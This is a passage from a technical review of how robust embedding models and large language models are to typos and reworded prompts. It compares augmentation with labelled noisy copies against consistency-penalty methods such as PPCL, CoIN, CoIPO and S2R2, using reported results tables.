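Many recent embedding models, which produce the vectors for dense retrieval, start from large language models instead of BERT. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelled one word per MS MARCO query and measured how much of its nDCG@10 each model lost:

| Model | Share of score lost (%) |
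|---|---|
| Contriever (BERT-type) | about 42 |
| BGE-M3 (BERT-type) | about 17 |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE (built from language models) | 6–12 |
| DIVER and ReasonEmbed (built from language models, specialized in reasoning) | about 27 |

For comparison, on misspelled queries BERT lost 57% of its MRR@10 when trained on clean queries and 23% when trained with dual self-teaching, while CharacterBERT lost 13% with dual self-teaching. The measures differ, but the best newer models appear to tolerate typos at least as well as the older ones did with dual self-teaching. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining on noisy web text may be the reason, though their tests don't establish this. The weaker results for DIVER and ReasonEmbed show that using a large language model is not enough by itself to make a search model tolerate typos.

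Typos are no longer the main problem for the better models. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered the performance of all the models on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that embedding models based on Mistral-7B handled social media typos better than those based on BERT or T5.

These studies tested existing models and trained none of them with a consistency penalty. The closest recent training experiment, *QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used augmentation. It trained BGE, a smaller embedding model, on questions of which 20% contained errors, then used it to find passages for a language model that answers questions. The scores are F1 for the answers, averaged over six datasets and two language models.

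| Questions with errors | Training on clean questions | Training with 20% misspelled | With a trained corrector as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.84 | 42.33 | 42.33 |
| 20% | 38.04 | 39.09 | 40.16 |
| 40% | 34.39 | 35.08 | 37.52 |

With errors in 40% of the questions, augmentation raised the score by 0.69 points. It also raised the score by 0.49 points when there were no errors, so little of the improvement was specific to typos. The corrector added another 2.44 points. Its advantage was that the language model that writes the answer also received the corrected question, which no change to the embedding model could achieve.

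## Results in large language models

Training on labelled noisy prompts can almost eliminate the effect of typos in instructions on a large language model's performance. In the most relevant experiment, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 84.2% on clean instructions and 71.9% on misspelled ones. After training on labelled noisy prompts, it scored 84.2% on both. A consistency penalty raised the score on misspelled instructions only slightly, to 84.5%. The penalty raised smaller models' scores on misspelled instructions by more, but it raised their scores on clean instructions by at least as much.

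Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, does not make models more robust to typos. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often lost at least as much accuracy to typos as their base versions.

### Comparing answers to two prompts

In a language model, a penalty on outputs works much like the decoder penalty in translation. The model processes the clean prompt and the misspelled prompt, each followed by the same reference answer, and the penalty compares the next-token distributions only at the answer's tokens.

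Suppose the clean prompt is "Is this review positive or negative?", the misspelled prompt is "Is this reveiw positve or negative?", and the answer is "positive". The misspelled prompt probably has more tokens, but the answer has the same tokens after both prompts, so the predictions can be compared token by token. If the answer is one token, the penalty compares two distributions over the whole vocabulary, much as it would compare two distributions over labels in classification.

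The later tokens in a long answer may contribute little because the model can often predict them from the reference answer, as in translation.

### Labels, a penalty, or both

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, tested a penalty with and without labelled noisy copies. Their method, PPCL, is combined training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

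λ₁·CE(x, y) + λ₂·CE(x′, y) + λ₃·JS(x, x′)

LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, was trained on requests to a voice assistant. It had to name the user's intent, such as setting an alarm, and label the details, such as the time. The noisy copies of these requests contained sound-alikes, synonyms or paraphrases rather than typos. In one sound-alike, "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", and the model took "mi moore" for a person and tried to look up a contact.

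The table shows how much of its clean score the model lost on altered requests from MASSIVE, the largest of the three datasets, averaged over the three kinds of alteration.

| Added to the loss on clean text | Altered copies | Loss on intents (%) | Loss on details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 13.1 | 22.2 |
| Penalty | 3,000–6,000 | 11.9 | 18.6 |
| Labels | 3,000–6,000 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
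| Labels | about 50,000 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Labels and penalty | 3,000–6,000 | 5.4 | 7.7 |

Most of the improvement again came from the labels, and the penalty had little effect without them. This may be partly because the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives only a weak gradient when the model assigns almost no probability to the correct answer on the altered prompt.

Adding the consistency penalty to training with labels helped more here than in the earlier classification experiments. It improved the result in all 18 comparisons, across three datasets, three kinds of alteration and two tasks. For sound-alikes, the kind of alteration closest to typos, training with labels cut the loss on details from 40.8% to 18.4%, and adding the penalty cut it further to 15.4%.

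Qiang and colleagues emphasize that PPCL beat augmentation on average with a tenth as many altered copies, but this comparison overstates PPCL's advantage. For sound-alikes, augmentation did no better with 50,000 copies than with 3,000. For details in paraphrased requests, the larger augmentation did better than PPCL, with a loss of 4.2% against 6.4%.

The gain from the penalty is also a little uncertain, partly because Qiang and colleagues tuned the three weights for each dataset. They also report only relative losses for these runs, and a relative loss can shrink merely because the clean score has fallen.

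### Pushing other prompts away

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, added a contrastive loss to ordinary training. Their method, CoIN, applies this loss to the model's internal vectors at the last token of the answer. It pulls two vectors together when the question and answer are the same but the instruction is worded differently, and pushes them apart when the instruction is the same but the question and answer differ. Pushing apart examples from unrelated tasks had barely helped, because the model could already distinguish them.

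CoIN was used to train Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that follows instructions, on 52,000 examples from FLAN, a collection of datasets rewritten as instructions. Each example had two wordings. On instructions with typos, replaced words, random strings or new wordings, the model's average accuracy was 2.5 points higher with CoIN than with ordinary training on the same data. CoIN's training used only rewordings, so some of the benefit carried over to typos, but the experiment doesn't show whether CoIN would still help a model that had trained on typos.

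Anyone reusing CoIN should check how the code sets the weight on the contrastive loss. Yan and colleagues describe scaling this loss to the size of the ordinary loss, with an upper bound of 1,000 on the weight. But their printed formula takes the larger of the scaling factor and 1,000, which makes 1,000 a minimum. If the ordinary loss is 0.5 and the contrastive loss is 0.01, the weight should be 50 according to the description, so the contrastive loss would contribute 0.5. The formula gives a weight of 1,000 and a contribution of 10, which would dominate training.

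CoIPO, the method in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, applies the contrastive idea to outputs. Its loss compares the model's predictions for the same answer after three prompts:

KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ other)

"Other" is a clean prompt for a different task. The first term pulls the noisy prompt's distribution towards its clean version's, and the second pushes it away from the other task's.

This loss has no lower limit, whereas CoIN's contrastive loss cannot fall below zero. Suppose the noisy distribution is (0.6, 0.4), the clean one is (0.9, 0.1) and the other task's is (0.05, 0.95). The loss is 0.31 − 1.14, or about −0.83. If the other task's distribution moves to (0.005, 0.995), the loss falls to −2.20, even though the noisy and clean distributions are no closer.

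The printed loss also has no cross-entropy term. For a one-token answer, nothing in it favours the right answer over a wrong one. Yet CoIPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on clean prompts by almost 9 points, so training probably also included an ordinary loss on the labels. That would make CoIPO a form of combined training.

### Typos in the instructions

In the closest thing to a direct test on typos, CoIPO's developers trained models on clean and noisy FLAN prompts. The noise consisted of typos, replaced words, random strings and irrelevant sentences. They then tested the models on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, with the same kinds of noise in the instructions. In one example, "decide" became "decmde" and "reply" became "repvly".

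The table shows accuracy in percent for three sizes of Qwen2.5. "Labels" means fine-tuning on noisy prompts with the correct answers.

| Model | Training | Clean | Typos | Robustness drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 75.25 | 72.13 | 3.12 |
| 7B | Labels | 77.94 | 78.03 | −0.09 |
| 7B | CoIN | 82.93 | 81.75 | 1.18 |
| 7B | CoIPO | 83.88 | 83.92 | −0.04 |
| 14B | None | 80.00 | 74.63 | 5.37 |
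| 14B | Labels | 80.18 | 79.63 | 0.55 |
| 14B | CoIN | 74.87 | 66.43 | 8.44 |
| 14B | CoIPO | 84.98 | 83.88 | 1.10 |
| 72B | None | 84.20 | 71.93 | 12.27 |
| 72B | Labels | 84.20 | 84.18 | 0.02 |
| 72B | CoIN | 82.78 | 81.97 | 0.81 |
| 72B | CoIPO | 85.44 | 84.53 | 0.91 |

On misspelled instructions, CoIPO's lead over training with labels shrank from 5.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 4.3 at 14 billion and 0.4 at 72 billion. On clean instructions, its lead was 5.9, 4.8 and 1.2 points, so none of its advantage came from a smaller drop in score when instructions were misspelled. Training with labels had already cut that drop to about half a point or less, which left little for CoIPO to remove.

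Alpaca shows the same pattern. CoIPO scored 61.0% on misspelled instructions, compared with 54.1% for training on labels, but its score fell more between clean and misspelled instructions, by 6.0 points compared with 3.2. CoIPO is still the better choice on these numbers, since users care about the score rather than the drop.

However, the label baseline looks weak. Fine-tuning lowered Alpaca's clean accuracy from 62.0% to 41.0% at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task with only two possible answers. Labelled examples should not make a model that much worse. The paper gives one learning rate for all methods, which may have suited CoIPO better. It also lists a single random seed, so the 0.4-point lead at 72 billion parameters is hard to distinguish from chance.

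The push away from other tasks contributed little to CoIPO's scores. A variant that compared only the answer's log-probabilities under two prompts scored 83.5% on typos with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 83.9% for CoIPO. With Alpaca, the variant scored slightly higher than CoIPO.

CoIPO did not seem to damage other abilities. Compared with the untrained model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen improved from 75.7% to 84.8% on GSM8K and from 36.4% to 43.2% on a programming test. The 7-billion-parameter version improved on GSM8K but fell from 35.6% to 32.8% on the programming test. The developers did not run these tests on the model trained with labels, so the penalty may not have caused these changes.

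They also tried BATprompt, which rewrites a noisy prompt before the model answers it. It scored 73.9% on typos, less than two points above the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and added 16 seconds per prompt. An ordinary spellchecker would be much faster, but they did not test one.

### Comparing summaries segment by segment

In a long answer, a typo may do all its damage in one place. A summary of a misspelled article can match the original summary almost everywhere and still get a name or a number wrong, and an average over all tokens hides this. S2R2, introduced in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, tries to catch such errors by comparing segments:

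1. Run the model on the clean and the noisy article, each with the same reference summary.
2. Split the summary at punctuation marks and average the internal vectors within each segment.
3. Match the two sets of segments by optimal transport, and compute how far each segment has drifted, based on cosine distance.
4. Penalize the average drift plus a smooth version of the largest drift.

If d is the drift of a segment, the smooth maximum is

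(1/β)·log Σ e^(β·d)

With β = 10, drifts of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.70, and three drifts of 0.3 give 0.41. Both sets average 0.3, so the extra term makes the penalty larger when the damage is concentrated in one segment.

The matching step seems unnecessary if both copies use the same reference summary, because the segments already correspond one to one. It would matter if the penalty compared summaries the model had written itself.

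The full loss also includes the usual cross-entropy and a term that limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's attention weights. The table shows how much typos changed ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summary, though the typo test also deleted some words. BART and T5 are older, smaller models, and R3F and SMART are earlier consistency methods.

| Model and dataset | R3F (%) | SMART (%) | S2R2 (%) |
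|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| BART, XSum news | 3.2 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| T5, PubMed medical articles | 12.7 | 5.1 | 32.3 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed medical articles | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.0 |

S2R2 has no clear advantage over SMART in these tests, except perhaps in the last, but there its summaries changed more in meaning than those of the other two methods. With T5, typos changed only about 8% of the words in S2R2's summaries, but ROUGE-L changed by almost a third. The developers suggest that some of the lost overlap could reflect valid rewording.

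The method did better when the test dataset differed from the training dataset. When BART was trained on CNN/DailyMail and tested on misspelled PubMed articles, its ROUGE-L changed by 0.1% with S2R2, 1.4% with SMART and 9.5% with R3F.

The experiment doesn't show whether S2R2 is better than augmentation, because it includes no model trained only on labelled noisy articles. It also doesn't separate the effect of the segment penalty from that of the limit on attention weights.

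### A controlled comparison on new tasks

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (September 2026), Sadrieh and Štefánik compared PPCL and CoIN with simpler ways of training on the same kind of data. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not used in training. The prompts varied in wording and structure rather than spelling. For example, one version of a question asked the model to "select the most plausible cause", and another asked for the more likely continuation of a sentence.

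The simplest method used one wording per dataset. Others used several wordings, either mixed at random or with only one wording in each batch (the group of examples used for a single update). All the methods used ordinary labels and no penalty.

The table gives ROUGE-L on the new tasks, first averaged over all wordings and then for the worst wording of each dataset.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
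|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Several, mixed | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| Several, one per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

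The second row is the fairest baseline for the penalties because it uses the same restricted set as PPCL and CoIN, which need wordings that share the same answer. Compared with this baseline, the penalties either didn't help the two small models or made them worse. The 8-billion-parameter models had slightly higher average scores with a penalty in three of the four comparisons.

Using one wording per batch was the best method for the small models. It raised the worst-wording score of Llama3.2-1B from 0.210 to 0.363, while PPCL reached 0.316. When Sadrieh and Štefánik instead trained that model on a single wording for five times as long, its worst-wording score rose only to 0.242.

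The two main exceptions were CoIN, which had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, and PPCL, which did best on Llama3.1-8B when the researchers scored the model by which listed answer it ranked highest. PPCL's average accuracy in that test was 58.7%, against 56.4% for the best method without a penalty. No method came close to eliminating the gap between the best and worst wordings, which remained at 40% to 57% of performance.

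Sadrieh and Štefánik's gradient measurements suggest why it helped to keep different wordings out of the same batch. When measured separately, the gradients from different wordings pointed in only roughly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. On 57% to 64% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs. The conflict was strongest in the model's early layers, which are closest to the surface form of the text.

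Gradient conflict could matter for typos, because a consistency penalty requires the clean and misspelled copies in the same update. But a misspelled copy is much closer to the original than a restructured prompt is, so the two gradients may conflict less. One could test this with little compute by training on clean and misspelled prompts in separate batches and comparing the result with mixed batches.

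### Why the penalties did not carry over

A penalty can fail because training doesn't reduce it, or because reducing it doesn't help on new inputs. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the penalized quantities after training and found mainly the second problem.

CoIN separated the vectors it was meant to separate at the end of the answer, scoring 0.74 to 0.79 on its measure of separation, while no other method scored above 0.063. But at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to start answering, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best method without a penalty. This is probably because the vector at the end of the answer already reflects the answer, so the model can tell examples apart there without understanding the prompts any better. Activation consistency training avoids this shortcut by comparing vectors inside the prompt.

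PPCL made outputs more consistent across wordings on the training tasks but not on new tasks. For Llama3.2-1B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between outputs for different wordings on new examples of the training tasks was 0.109 after training on one wording, about 0.03 after training on several, and 0.024 with PPCL. On new tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL and between 0.070 and 0.084 with the other methods.

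On the familiar tasks, training with labels on varied prompts had already removed most of the divergence, so PPCL's penalty removed only a little more. Training without a penalty can also reduce the divergence caused by typos. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* reports that further training on noisy text cut the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between a language model's clean and noisy outputs from 0.30 to 0.17 at a character noise level of 0.1. A penalty could still reduce the remaining divergence, but the study did not test one.

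Qiang and colleagues may have found a benefit from PPCL because they trained and tested on the same tasks, as CoIPO's developers also appear to have done, at least in part. Someone training a model to sort misspelled customer messages will also use it on the task it was trained for, so poor results on unrelated tasks may not matter much to them. Such results matter more to a developer who wants a general assistant to tolerate typos in any request.

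Several features of the experiment limit what it says about typos:

- Its prompts differ in wording, framing and the order of the answer options. A typo penalty has a simpler job and might carry over to new tasks more easily.
- PPCL averaged the output distributions over all answer tokens before comparing them, because different wordings can give answers of different lengths. If the clean output is "red blue" and the noisy one is "blue red", the averages are the same and the penalty is zero. Clean–noisy pairs share an answer, so a typo penalty can compare the outputs token by token.
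- Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for every model and loss, but tuned PPCL's penalty weight only on the two small models. On Qwen3-0.6B, weights from 0.1 to 10 gave similar scores and 100 ruined the model.
- They took CoIN's weight of 1,000 from Yan and colleagues without tuning it. If their code uses 1,000 as a fixed multiplier, as their own formula suggests, the contrastive loss may have been far too strong.
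- The largest models had 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks had short answers.

### Voting without labels

Consistency training can work without labels by using the majority vote among a model's own answers as the target. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, gave a model each question in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of the wordings produced the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer to all of them. They also added a divergence penalty that pulled outputs that were uncertain or disagreed with the majority towards the average of the most confident majority outputs.

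With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets, training on the majority answer raised the average F1 score by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7. Adding the penalty increased the F1 gain slightly, to 8.9 points, and left the agreement gain almost unchanged at 11.6. An older method that only trained the model to make all its outputs similar, without a vote, raised F1 by 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement.

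The vote helped only when the majority was usually right. On a dataset about word meanings, where the original model's F1 was just 11.5, the full method raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered F1 to 10.0.

Hejabi and colleagues did not test typos. A developer could adapt their method by taking a majority vote over the model's answers to a clean prompt and several misspelled copies. But the answer to the clean prompt is usually the most reliable, and the majority answer from the misspelled copies could replace it. It would probably be safer to train on the clean prompt's answer alone, with a confidence threshold like that of Xie and colleagues.
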